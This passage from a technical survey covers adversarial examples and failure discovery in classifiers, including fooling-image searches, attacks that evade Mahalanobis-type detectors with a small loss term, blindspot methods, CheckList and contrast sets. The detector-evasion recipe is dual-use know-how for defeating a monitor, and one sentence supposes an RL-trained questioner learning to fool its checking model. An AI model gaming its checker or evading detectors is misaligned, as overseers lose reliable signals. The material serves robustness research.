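$$\Delta_\perp = \Delta - \frac{g\cdot\Delta}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\, g$$

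4. It moves x by ηΔ⊥, where η is 0.01.
5. It adds a small step against g, of at most 0.002 per pixel value, to restore any confidence lost to curvature. A running average smooths these corrections.
6. It stops if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below that of the source image. Otherwise it repeats, up to 400 times.

Here is one step on a made-up image with two pixels, u and v. Suppose the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) with s = 8u + 6v − 5. The source image (0.8, 0.2) has s = 2.6 and a confidence of 93.1%. The target (0.1, 0.3) has s = −2.4 and a confidence of 8.3%. The difference between them is (−0.7, 0.1), and removing its part along the gradient, (−0.4, −0.3), leaves (−0.3, 0.4). With η = 0.1, the image moves to (0.77, 0.24), and the distance to the target falls from 0.707 to 0.673. There s is still 2.6, so the confidence hasn't changed, whereas moving a tenth of the way straight towards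 the target would have lowered it to 89.1%. The correction in step 5 then raises the confidence by about 0.1 percentage points.

In two dimensions, this walk ends near (0.5, 0.6), the point on the level line closest to the target but still 0.5 away from it. With a photograph, the walk has much more freedom, because it has to avoid only one direction out of 150,528 at each step. If the gradient were unrelated to the difference between the two images, the part of the difference removed to avoid that direction would typically be only about 1/√150,528, or 0.3%, of its full length.

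The published distances suggest that the walk runs almost straight towards the target. If each step covered a full 1% of the remaining distance, 100 steps would leave 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of it. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the root-mean-square pixel difference from the target was 0.141 after 100 steps, 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300, so each further 100 steps left about 37% of the difference. The small corrections still matter, because the average difference at the end was 0.093 without them and 0.007 with corrections of at most 0.0002 per pixel value.

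### Results on four ImageNet networks

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. For each of about 1,000 source images, they chose five random targets from other classes. They then measured confidence in the source label at points on the straight line from the source to the end of each walk, and at 66 evenly spaced points in each triangle formed by a source image and the ends of two of its walks. The first two columns of numbers compare the end of the walk with the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of triangle points where confidence was no more than 0.2 below its value at the source.

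| Network | Root-mean-square pixel difference | Largest pixel difference | Confidence, source | Confidence, lines | Confidence, triangles | Share of triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.008 | 0.046 | 99% | 96% | 56% | 53% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.029 | 0.746 | 88% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.116 | 85% | 94% | 68% | 71% |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | 0.046 | 0.821 | 76% | 73% | 59% | 63% |

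For the ordinary ResNet-50, the final image is close enough to the target to be the usual kind of adversarial example too. The largest difference in any pixel value averages about 12/255, so a standard attack that started from the terrier, aimed for "goose" and was allowed slightly larger pixel changes than normal could find a similar image. The new finding is that the model confidently predicts "goose" all along the straight line between this image and the original goose.

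A network usually doesn't stay confident along the straight line between an ordinary adversarial example and an image of the class it is mistaken for. Balasubramanian and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of images and attacked the first image in each pair until the network gave it the second image's label. The network was confident in that label at both ends of the line between the attacked image and the second image, but its median confidence fell to nearly zero in between. A curved path of high confidence might still connect them.

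Long lines of constant confidence are possible partly because many networks are piecewise linear. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region a given output changes along only one direction. To keep that output constant, a line that crosses n regions must be perpendicular to n directions, which normally leaves d − n of the d input dimensions. If d is about 150,500, a line through 1,000 regions still has about 149,500 dimensions available. Many such lines can therefore exist, but this doesn't guarantee that one of them leads towards a particular terrier image.

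### The star shape

A set is star-like if it contains a centre from which the straight line to every other point in the set stays inside the set. Balasubramanian and colleagues infer that the superlevel sets contain a star-like set with the source image at its centre and an arm reaching towards each target image. They suggest that it may have as many arms as there are images in all the other classes.

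The measurements along the lines support the existence of the arms tested. In the triangles, about half of the sampled points for the ordinary ResNet-50 had much lower confidence than the source, so high-confidence images only partly fill the space between the arms. The arms also end abruptly, since confidence drops quickly when a line continues slightly past the end of a walk.

The number of arms is an extrapolation from five targets per source. It is plausible because the targets were random and the walks usually came close to them. But the experiment doesn't show that every image in the superlevel set connects to the source in a straight line, and it doesn't cover shapes with more dimensions than a triangle.

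If the estimate is right, the problem will be hard to fix with more training data. A developer could add examples to separate two classes that the network confuses, but here every class would have to be separated from images of every other class. Training directly on the ends of the walks would also be slow, because each walk takes 200 to 400 gradient steps, and each step takes about as long as a PGD step.

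### Does adversarial training enlarge these regions?

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks even less sensitive to large changes. For ResNet-50, average confidence in the triangles rose from 56% to 83%, although confidence on the source images was lower. The high-confidence region extends far beyond the 4/255 ball used in training. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' finding that robust networks often keep their label when a small edit changes a digit's class.

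The comparison isn't quite fair, because the walks on the adversarially trained network ended further from their targets. Its triangles therefore contain fewer images that strongly resemble another class. Stopping the walks early also raises the ordinary network's average triangle confidence, which was 91% after 100 steps but 56% after 400. But distance from the targets doesn't explain the whole difference. After 200 steps, the ordinary ResNet-50 was further from the targets than the adversarially trained one was at the end of its walks, but its triangle confidence was only 70%.

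The evidence from the other networks is weaker. Adversarial training lowered DeiT-S's average confidence in the triangles from 68% to 59%, and the ends of its walks contained visible traces of the source image. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network averaged 86% confidence in the triangles, and three adversarially trained ones averaged 79% to 89%. Across nearly all of each triangle, the adversarially trained networks' confidence was within 0.1 of their confidence on the source image, but that source confidence was only 63% to 75%, and their walks ended five to six times as far from the targets.

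### The boundary close to test images

These regions extend far in some directions, but their edges can be very close in others. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance to these edges from 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance increased slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and it usually stayed short in random directions between the ones they had found. So adversarial examples near these images are not the isolated points that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested they might be.

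Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the test images and made it flatter. For images from eight of the ten classes, it also increased the variety of wrong classes nearby. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the network's design or test accuracy did. These measurements cover only the area around test images, so they are not evidence for or against the distant arms that Balasubramanian and colleagues found.

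Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimated the size of the decision boundary. They sampled random points and counted how many were so close to the boundary that a tiny gradient-sign step changed the predicted label. They used small networks and varied the dropout rate, the fraction of units randomly switched off during training. In the convolutional networks, the boundary near the training images was generally smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. Far from the training data, the method was unreliable because the computed gradient was often zero.

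### Confident labels for nearly empty images

In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed that a network can be confident about images that people can't recognise, which they called fooling images. They used an evolutionary search to raise the network's confidence in a chosen class. One version of the search changed pixels directly, and the other changed a small network that turned pixel positions into colours, which produced regular patterns. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) report in *SPOOF* that the patterns reached a median confidence of 88.11% on AlexNet, while the directly edited images reached only 21.59%.

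People can't assign fooling images to any class, so these images have no true label and are not adversarial examples. An ImageNet classifier must still choose one of its 1,000 labels. The failure is its high confidence, which depends only on the differences between the logits. If one logit is 10 higher than each of the other 999, the network assigns that class a probability of 96%, even if the image contains almost nothing.

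Gupta and colleagues found a much simpler way to produce such images. Their method, SPOOF, starts with a black image and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random pixel and one of its three colour channels.
2. Give that channel a random value between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the change if it raises the network's confidence in the chosen class, and undo it otherwise.

The method needs the network's output probabilities but not its gradients. The table shows the results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes after 50,000 queries per class.

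| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Classes fooled | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 100% | 3.62% |

The means are much lower than the medians for AlexNet and ResNet-50, so some classes remained difficult to imitate. The vision transformer had no such classes and was also the quickest to fool, reaching a median of 95% after 13,700 queries.

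Evolutionary search also works better with enough queries than the 2015 results suggested. When Gupta and colleagues gave the direct pixel search the same 50,000 queries per class, it reached a median confidence of 99.91% on AlexNet and 79.51% on ResNet-50. SPOOF changed far fewer pixels and was faster, taking 0.58 hours for all the classes on ResNet-50, compared with 3.06 hours for the direct search and 75 hours for the pattern search. Starting with a white image also worked, but more slowly, and starting with random pixels worked least well.

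All three networks are several years old and had ordinary training, so the results may not apply to the strongest current classifiers or to adversarially trained ones.

### Adding a class for fooling images

Gupta and colleagues tried to defend each network by adding a 1,001st class for fooling images and retraining it with 10,000 such images. When they attacked the retrained networks, SPOOF still reached median confidences of 97.24% on AlexNet, 99.72% on ResNet-50 and 99.99% on ViT-B/16.

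These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the second attack used 150,000 queries per class instead of 50,000. Retraining made SPOOF slower but didn't stop it. Retraining worked well in one case, lowering the median confidence that the direct pixel search reached on ResNet-50 from 79.51% to 2.60% with the same number of queries. It didn't protect the vision transformer from the same search, which still reached 99.95%.

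Gupta and colleagues also limited the retraining to the last layer of each network, so the features that layer used stayed the same. Their results show that adding a new class on top of existing features is a weak defence, but not how well a network would do if all its layers had learned from fooling images.

### Photographs degraded past recognition

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, starts with an ordinary photograph and destroys it while the network keeps the correct label. This reverses the usual attack. The search lowers the loss for the original label y, and the size limit becomes a minimum:

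$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2 \ge \varepsilon_l \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') = y$$

If a gradient step brings x′ closer to x than ε_l, the program pushes x′ back out. The attack succeeded on almost every image, with confidence near 100%.

Five people then tried to name the object in some of the CIFAR-10 images or chose "cannot tell". Borji also tested VGG-11, which the attack had not used. For comparison, he tested both the people and VGG-11 on images with random noise of the same Euclidean length.

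| Length of change | Attacked ResNet-18 | People | People, random noise | VGG-11 | VGG-11, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 44% | 64% | 15% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 5% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

A change of length 16 typically alters each pixel value by 0.29. People recognised almost nothing at that length, though this result comes from only 12 answers. They did about as badly with random noise, so the size of the change may explain most of the drop in recognition. Unusually, ResNet-18 remained confident in its predictions.

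VGG-11 still identified nearly half of the most degraded images, which suggests that the images kept some information about the object that people couldn't use. This information was often specific to one network. When Borji attacked a small vision transformer instead, ResNet-18 identified only 12% of the resulting images, close to the 10% expected by chance. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the share that a second network identified fell to zero as the changes grew.

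### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to flag inputs that are unlike the training data. The simplest one flags images for which the network's highest class probability is low. Another computes an energy score from the logits zᵢ and flags images for which it is high:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Borji set each detector to flag 5% of ordinary images. Both of these detectors flagged 0% of his degraded images. We would expect this, because the attack makes the network more confident, and the detectors check for signs of low confidence.

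A third detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. It compares the image's features h, taken from a late layer, with the average features μ_c of each class:

$$d(x)^2 = \min_c\ (h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ describes how the features normally vary, so a small shift in a feature that hardly varies in the training data counts for a lot. The table shows how often two of the detectors flagged various kinds of CIFAR-10 inputs.

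| Images | Highest probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, which belong to no CIFAR-10 class | 53% | 70% |
| PGD examples | 0% | 98% |
| Degraded images, ResNet-18 | 0% | 100% |
| Degraded images, vision transformer | 0% | at most 50% |

On ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis detector also flagged every image with a change of length 1, although people identified 88% of those, so it was not simply recognising illegible images. It probably responds to the way gradient attacks alter the features. The measure of distance matters too. A detector that compared the direction of an image's features with those of the nearest training images caught none of the degraded images, just as the feature distance used by Zhang and colleagues couldn't pick out rescaled digits.

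An attacker who knows about the Mahalanobis detector can avoid it by adding the distance to the loss:

$$L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda\, d(x')$$

With λ = 0.001, detection on ResNet-18 fell from 100% to 0%. The attack still succeeded every time, and the changes were as large as before. A second detector fitted to different data also caught none of the images, so the attacker doesn't need to know the detector's exact parameters. Very large values of λ made the attack fail, but the attacker can choose a small one. An attack on the features of two layers at once evaded all four Mahalanobis-type detectors that Borji tried.

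One of those detectors, which estimated the normal variation separately for each class, caught none of the adaptive attacks when Borji set its threshold with images he had not used to fit it. It had seemed to resist the attack earlier, when he used the same images for both steps, but that version also raised a false alarm on 77% of new ordinary images.

Adversarial training didn't prevent the degraded images either. A network with 45% robust accuracy under PGD kept the original label on all of them, and the small-λ attack also evaded its Mahalanobis detector. There is little reason to expect such training to help, because it teaches a network to keep its prediction under small changes, and this attack succeeds when the prediction stays the same.

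## Finding failures without an attack

A tester who doesn't know which changes will fool a classifier can look for patterns in its errors on ordinary images. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that do this automatically. It defines a blindspot as a set of images that share a feature people can name and on which the classifier does significantly worse than on other images. For example, some skin cancer classifiers perform differently when a doctor has drawn on the skin around the lesion with a surgical marker.

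This sense is narrower than the one in this reference, because the errors must occur on unaltered images that have something in common. It is also nearly the reverse of the sense used for rescaled digits, which the network classified correctly until someone attacked them. Below, "failing group" means a set of such unaltered images. A standard attack doesn't reveal failing groups because its result is a single accuracy for the whole test set. If a group makes up 2% of the images, misclassifying all of them lowers that accuracy by only two points.

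### Clustering a classifier's mistakes

If every image had tags such as "snow" or "night", a tester could compute the accuracy for each tag. Most datasets have few tags, and the tester would have to guess which ones to add. Discovery methods usually work without them, in three steps:

1. A network turns each image into a list of features. This may be the classifier itself or a separate model such as CLIP.
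2. A program looks for clusters of images that have similar features and that the classifier handles similarly.
3. A person looks at each cluster and describes what its images have in common.

Plumb and colleagues' own method, PlaneSpot, takes all the images of one class and compresses the classifier's features to two numbers per image, s₁ and s₂, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then adds p, the classifier's confidence in the correct class, to give each image the coordinates

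$$r(x) = \big(s_1(x),\ s_2(x),\ w\,p(x)\big)$$

A larger weight w makes the clusters depend more on confidence and less on the features. PlaneSpot fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to these points and ranks the resulting clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 50 images with 20 errors scores 0.4 × 20 = 8, so it ranks above a cluster of five images that are all wrong, which scores 5.

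### Scoring discovery methods with planted failures

A high error rate doesn't show that a method has found a real failing group. A random sample of misclassified images has an error rate of 100% but no common feature. Even a cluster with a clear theme can mislead. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly labels 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returned only the misclassified 10% would make it look as if the classifier failed on all such photographs.

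In the SpotCheck test, researchers know every failing group because they planted it. A program draws simple images containing squares, rectangles, circles or text in various colours, sizes and textures, and a ResNet-18 is trained to detect whether an image contains a square. To plant a failing group, such as images with both a square and a circle, the researchers give every training image in the group the wrong label. The trained networks correctly classified about 99% of images outside the planted groups and almost none inside them.

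The scoring compares each cluster Ĝ that a method returns with each planted group G. The cluster belongs to the group if

$$\frac{|\hat G \cap G|}{|\hat G|} \ge 0.8$$

A method has found a planted group if the clusters belonging to that group together contain at least 80% of its images. Suppose a planted group has 100 images, and a method returns two non-overlapping clusters of 50 images each that contain 45 and 42 of them. Both clusters belong to the group and together contain 87 of its images, so the method has found it. The discovery rate is the share of planted groups that a method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of its clusters that belong to no planted group.

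Plumb and colleagues ran four methods on 100 SpotCheck networks, each with one to three planted groups. They then planted groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in networks trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. They lowered both thresholds to 50% for this task because it was harder.

| Method | Source of features | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO |
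|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Adversarially robust network | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | The classifier itself | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | The classifier itself | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even with the looser thresholds, the best method found fewer than half of the planted groups in photographs. The false discovery rates make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they leave out the networks for which a method found nothing. COCO has no false discovery rates, because a network trained on photographs may also fail on groups that nobody planted, and a cluster that matches no planted group could be one of those.

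All four methods found a smaller share of the planted groups when a network had more of them. Many misses occurred because a method merged several groups into one cluster. Earlier evaluations mostly planted one group per network, so they probably made discovery look easier than it is. Groups defined by more features, which are also rarer, were harder for all four methods to find in photographs and for all but Spotlight in the drawn images.

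Every method also did worse on groups that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. Methods that used the classifier's own features were less affected by which property defined a group than methods that used another network's features. Settings mattered too, since two versions of Spotlight with nearly the same average score differed in whether they found broad or specific groups. Someone testing a real classifier can't choose the settings by checking them against its failing groups, because those groups aren't known in advance.

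Planted groups may also be easier to find than natural ones. Training on wrong labels teaches the network to treat the group as a separate kind of image, which could make it stand out in the network's features. Natural failing groups also rarely have an accuracy near zero. Plumb and colleagues accept that planted and natural failures may differ.

### Do people describe the clusters correctly?

A cluster is useful only if someone can work out from it where the classifier fails. Several of the same researchers tested this with failures that nobody had planted, in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023). They showed clusters of COCO photographs to 15 computer science students, who described the group of photographs they thought the model did badly on. A correct description might be "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected other photographs that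 fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the whole class.

Among descriptions that matched enough photographs, 73% of those for Domino's clusters were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random sets of misclassified images. Only the difference between Domino and the random sets was statistically significant. Although PlaneSpot had found the most planted groups, its clusters weren't the most useful to people.

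Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a cluster were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. They were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot clusters. A description can fit the photographs and still be wrong because, as in the zebra example, a method that favours errors may pick only the misclassified images from a group on which the model usually does well. Three students described each cluster, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the clusters. A developer should therefore test a description on new images before collecting data or retraining the model to fix the supposed problem.

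### Why gradients are a poor guide to changing words

Text makes it harder to search for failures with gradients. A language classifier turns each word into a vector, and the attacker can compute how the loss changes as that vector moves. But only a limited number of vectors correspond to words. A small PGD step from "good" lands on a vector that matches no word, and the nearest word is usually still "good". A large step may reach another word, but the gradient approximates how the loss changes only near the starting point.

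An attacker can use the gradient to rank possible replacements instead. If e_w is the vector for the word w, replacing w with w′ changes the loss by approximately

$$(e_{w'} - e_w)\cdot \nabla_{e_w} L$$

This estimate can be badly wrong because the jump between two words is large. In a made-up model, each word is a single number v and the loss is 2 + v − v²/2. The current word is at v = 0, where the loss is 2 and the gradient is 1. For replacements at v = 1 and v = 3, the estimated rises in loss are 1 and 3. The loss actually rises by 0.5 for the first word and falls by 1.5 for the second, so choosing the word with the higher estimate gives the wrong one.

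Distance between word vectors is also a poor guide to meaning. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences, so their vectors may be close together, but swapping one for the other reverses the meaning of a review. Moving the existing vectors cannot add a word, so it cannot produce a change such as inserting "not".

### CheckList

Instead of searching for harmful changes, a tester can write down what a model ought to do and check whether it does. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this idea from software testing into a method called CheckList. Testers go through a list of abilities, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and write up to three kinds of test for each. The tests need only the model's outputs, so they also work on commercial systems. Here is one test of each kind for a sentiment classifier, with the results for Google's system:

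- A *minimum functionality test* checks simple sentences with known answers. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food", which should be negative. Four negations, five verbs and ten things would give 200 sentences. Google's system failed on 76.4% of the sentences in this test.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about an airline shouldn't change its sentiment, but replacing place names changed 20.8% of the predictions.
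- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment more positive, but adding negative phrases like this raised the score by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

Invariance tests, like standard attacks, assume that the true label stays the same. A directional test can also catch a model whose prediction fails to change when it should. Both tests compare two predictions, so neither needs labelled data.

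Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial systems in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. They also tested RoBERTa, a research language model, after training it on film reviews. The table shows failure rates.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive or negative adjectives | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Random web addresses or user names added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 7.4% |
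| Place names changed | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 7.2% |
| Words between the negation and a positive adjective | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.2% |

These figures are for systems from several years ago. Because one template can produce hundreds of nearly identical sentences, the figures don't estimate how often the systems failed in practice, but they do show that ordinary test accuracy can hide a failure. BERT, another research model, correctly classified 91.5% of the film reviews containing a negation, but failed on 84.8% of the sentences that ended in "but it wasn't" or something similar.

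CheckList also helped people who already tested their models carefully. In a five-hour session, the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment system thought of about 30 tests, had time to build about 20, and found many faults it hadn't known about. In a separate study, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that detects whether two questions mean the same thing. Those without help found an average of 2.2 faults worth investigating. Those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2, so most of the benefit came from the list. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts the changes CheckList makes to inputs, such as adding typing errors and substituting synonyms, to test large language models.

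### Contrast sets

CheckList's template sentences are often simpler than real text. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) starts from real test items instead. Experts edit each item just enough to change the correct answer, without looking at how any model responds. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. For example, changing "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency" makes the phrase starting with "with" describe the demanding instead of the talks.

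If a model keeps its old answer after such an edit, it has made the same kind of error as a robust digit classifier that ignores a class-changing edit. Contrast sets can reveal this failure but can't rule it out, because nobody can write every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues call a model consistent on a set C(x) if it gets every item right:

$$\min_{(x',y')\in C(x)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y'\big] = 1$$

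They built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the state of the art on each. The table shows five of the datasets. The scores for the original and edited items are accuracies, except for numerical reading questions, where the score gives credit for partly correct answers.

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
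| Yes-or-no questions | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Statements about pairs of images | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Numerical reading questions | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| What a phrase describes | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

Consistency is always lower than accuracy on single items, so a low figure needs a baseline. In the film review and phrase tasks, each set has one original and one edited item. If the results on the two items were independent, the model would get both film reviews right 0.938 × 0.842 = 79% of the time, which is close to the measured 77.8%. For phrases, the same calculation gives 30%, but the measured figure is only 17.3%. The model therefore tended to get one sentence of a pair right and the other wrong, as it would if it gave the same answer to both. Gardner and colleagues also conclude that the model almost never changed its answer in response to the phrase.

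The edited items were not much harder for people. Human performance fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets where Gardner and colleagues tested it, including a drop from 94.3% to 93.9% on film reviews. Writing the edits took one to three minutes per item for most datasets, but about 15 minutes for the phrase task.

### Models that propose failing groups and write tests

Recent methods use other models for some of the describing and test-writing. *LADDER* (2024) uses GPT-4o to suggest attributes that a group of misclassified images might share. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to consider factors such as object attributes and image quality, and to list difficulties a vision system might have. Their program treats each difficulty as a possible failing group to search for, and uses the listed attributes to generate further hypotheses from the data.

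*DEXTER* (2025) starts from the classifier instead. It searches for words that strongly activate one of the classifier's classes, then uses CLIP to find images that match those words. The paper tests this on CelebA, in which few of the blond people are men, and Waterbirds, in which some water birds appear on land and some land birds on water. Both datasets have known failing groups, so these tests show whether a method can rediscover a known problem, but not how many of its other suggestions would be correct.

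*CB-SLICE* (2026) describes a model's failures using combinations of concepts that the model predicts. On Waterbirds, it found that a water background alone did not explain why the model mistook land birds for water birds. In another test, a model had to recognise two handwritten digits and add them. For one group of images, the model recognised both digits as 2 but gave their sum as 5, so the fault lay in the addition. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method's explanations are right.

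*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) takes the automation further by using rewards to train one model to ask questions that an image-text model gets wrong. Another image-text model checks the answers. The trained questioner found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and tested 11 skills that no other method had explored. But if the checking model misreads an image, a correct answer counts as a failure, and the questioner could learn to ask questions that confuse the checker. People would have to check a sample of the failures to show how often this happens.

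A person can also check the groups without labelling every error. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on errors in detecting toxic comments. An annotator judges whether selected errors belong to the same group, and the program selects the errors it is least certain about. On several groups, it reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available group labels. People had defined these groups beforehand, so the experiment measures how few labels the method needs to recover a known group.

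### Does repair carry over to other failures?

After finding a failing group, developers usually retrain the model with more emphasis on it. DEXTER uses distributionally robust optimisation, which lowers the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Its accuracy on the worst group was higher than that of earlier methods on CelebA and about the same on Waterbirds. LADDER trains a separate final layer for each suggested attribute and chooses among these layers for each new image. Neither method directly targets groups that the search missed.

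Zhiheng Li and colleagues found in two 2022 papers, cited by Plumb and colleagues, that methods for fixing a single failing group often made a model worse on others. A developer who measured only the repaired group would not notice the decline.

Written tests make it possible to measure how far a repair carries over, because the developer can leave some of them out of training. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, trained language models on CheckList tests for three tasks. They measured performance on new examples of the same tests, on tests left out of training, and on whole abilities left out of training, such as negation. Their score combines ordinary performance a with the average pass rate s on the tests:

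$$G = \frac{2as}{a+s}$$

The table compares ordinary training with training on a mix of ordinary data and tests. For sentiment, ordinary training gave 91.7% accuracy and a score of 72.9, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 60%.

| Task | Ordinary training | Mixture, same tests | Mixture, left-out tests | Mixture, left-out abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 |
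| Questions with the same meaning | 74.7 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 |

The repair would look like a large success on all three tasks if it were judged only by the tests used in training. For sentiment, much of the gain carried over, even to abilities the model had not practised. For reading comprehension, the score on left-out tests was slightly lower than without the repair. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) had found a similar limit for hate speech detectors, which improved on left-out tests of a practised ability but not on tests of other abilities.

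Mixing ordinary data with the tests also mattered. When Luz de Araujo and Roth finished training on the tests alone, the share of exactly correct answers on ordinary reading questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. The model had learned to pass the tests in a way that was useless for the task. They also tried seven techniques for improving generalisation, including distributionally robust optimisation, and none was best on every task. The most reliable approach was to train on ordinary data first and then on the mixture, which lowered performance on ordinary data by an average of 0.5 to 1.7 points, depending on the task.
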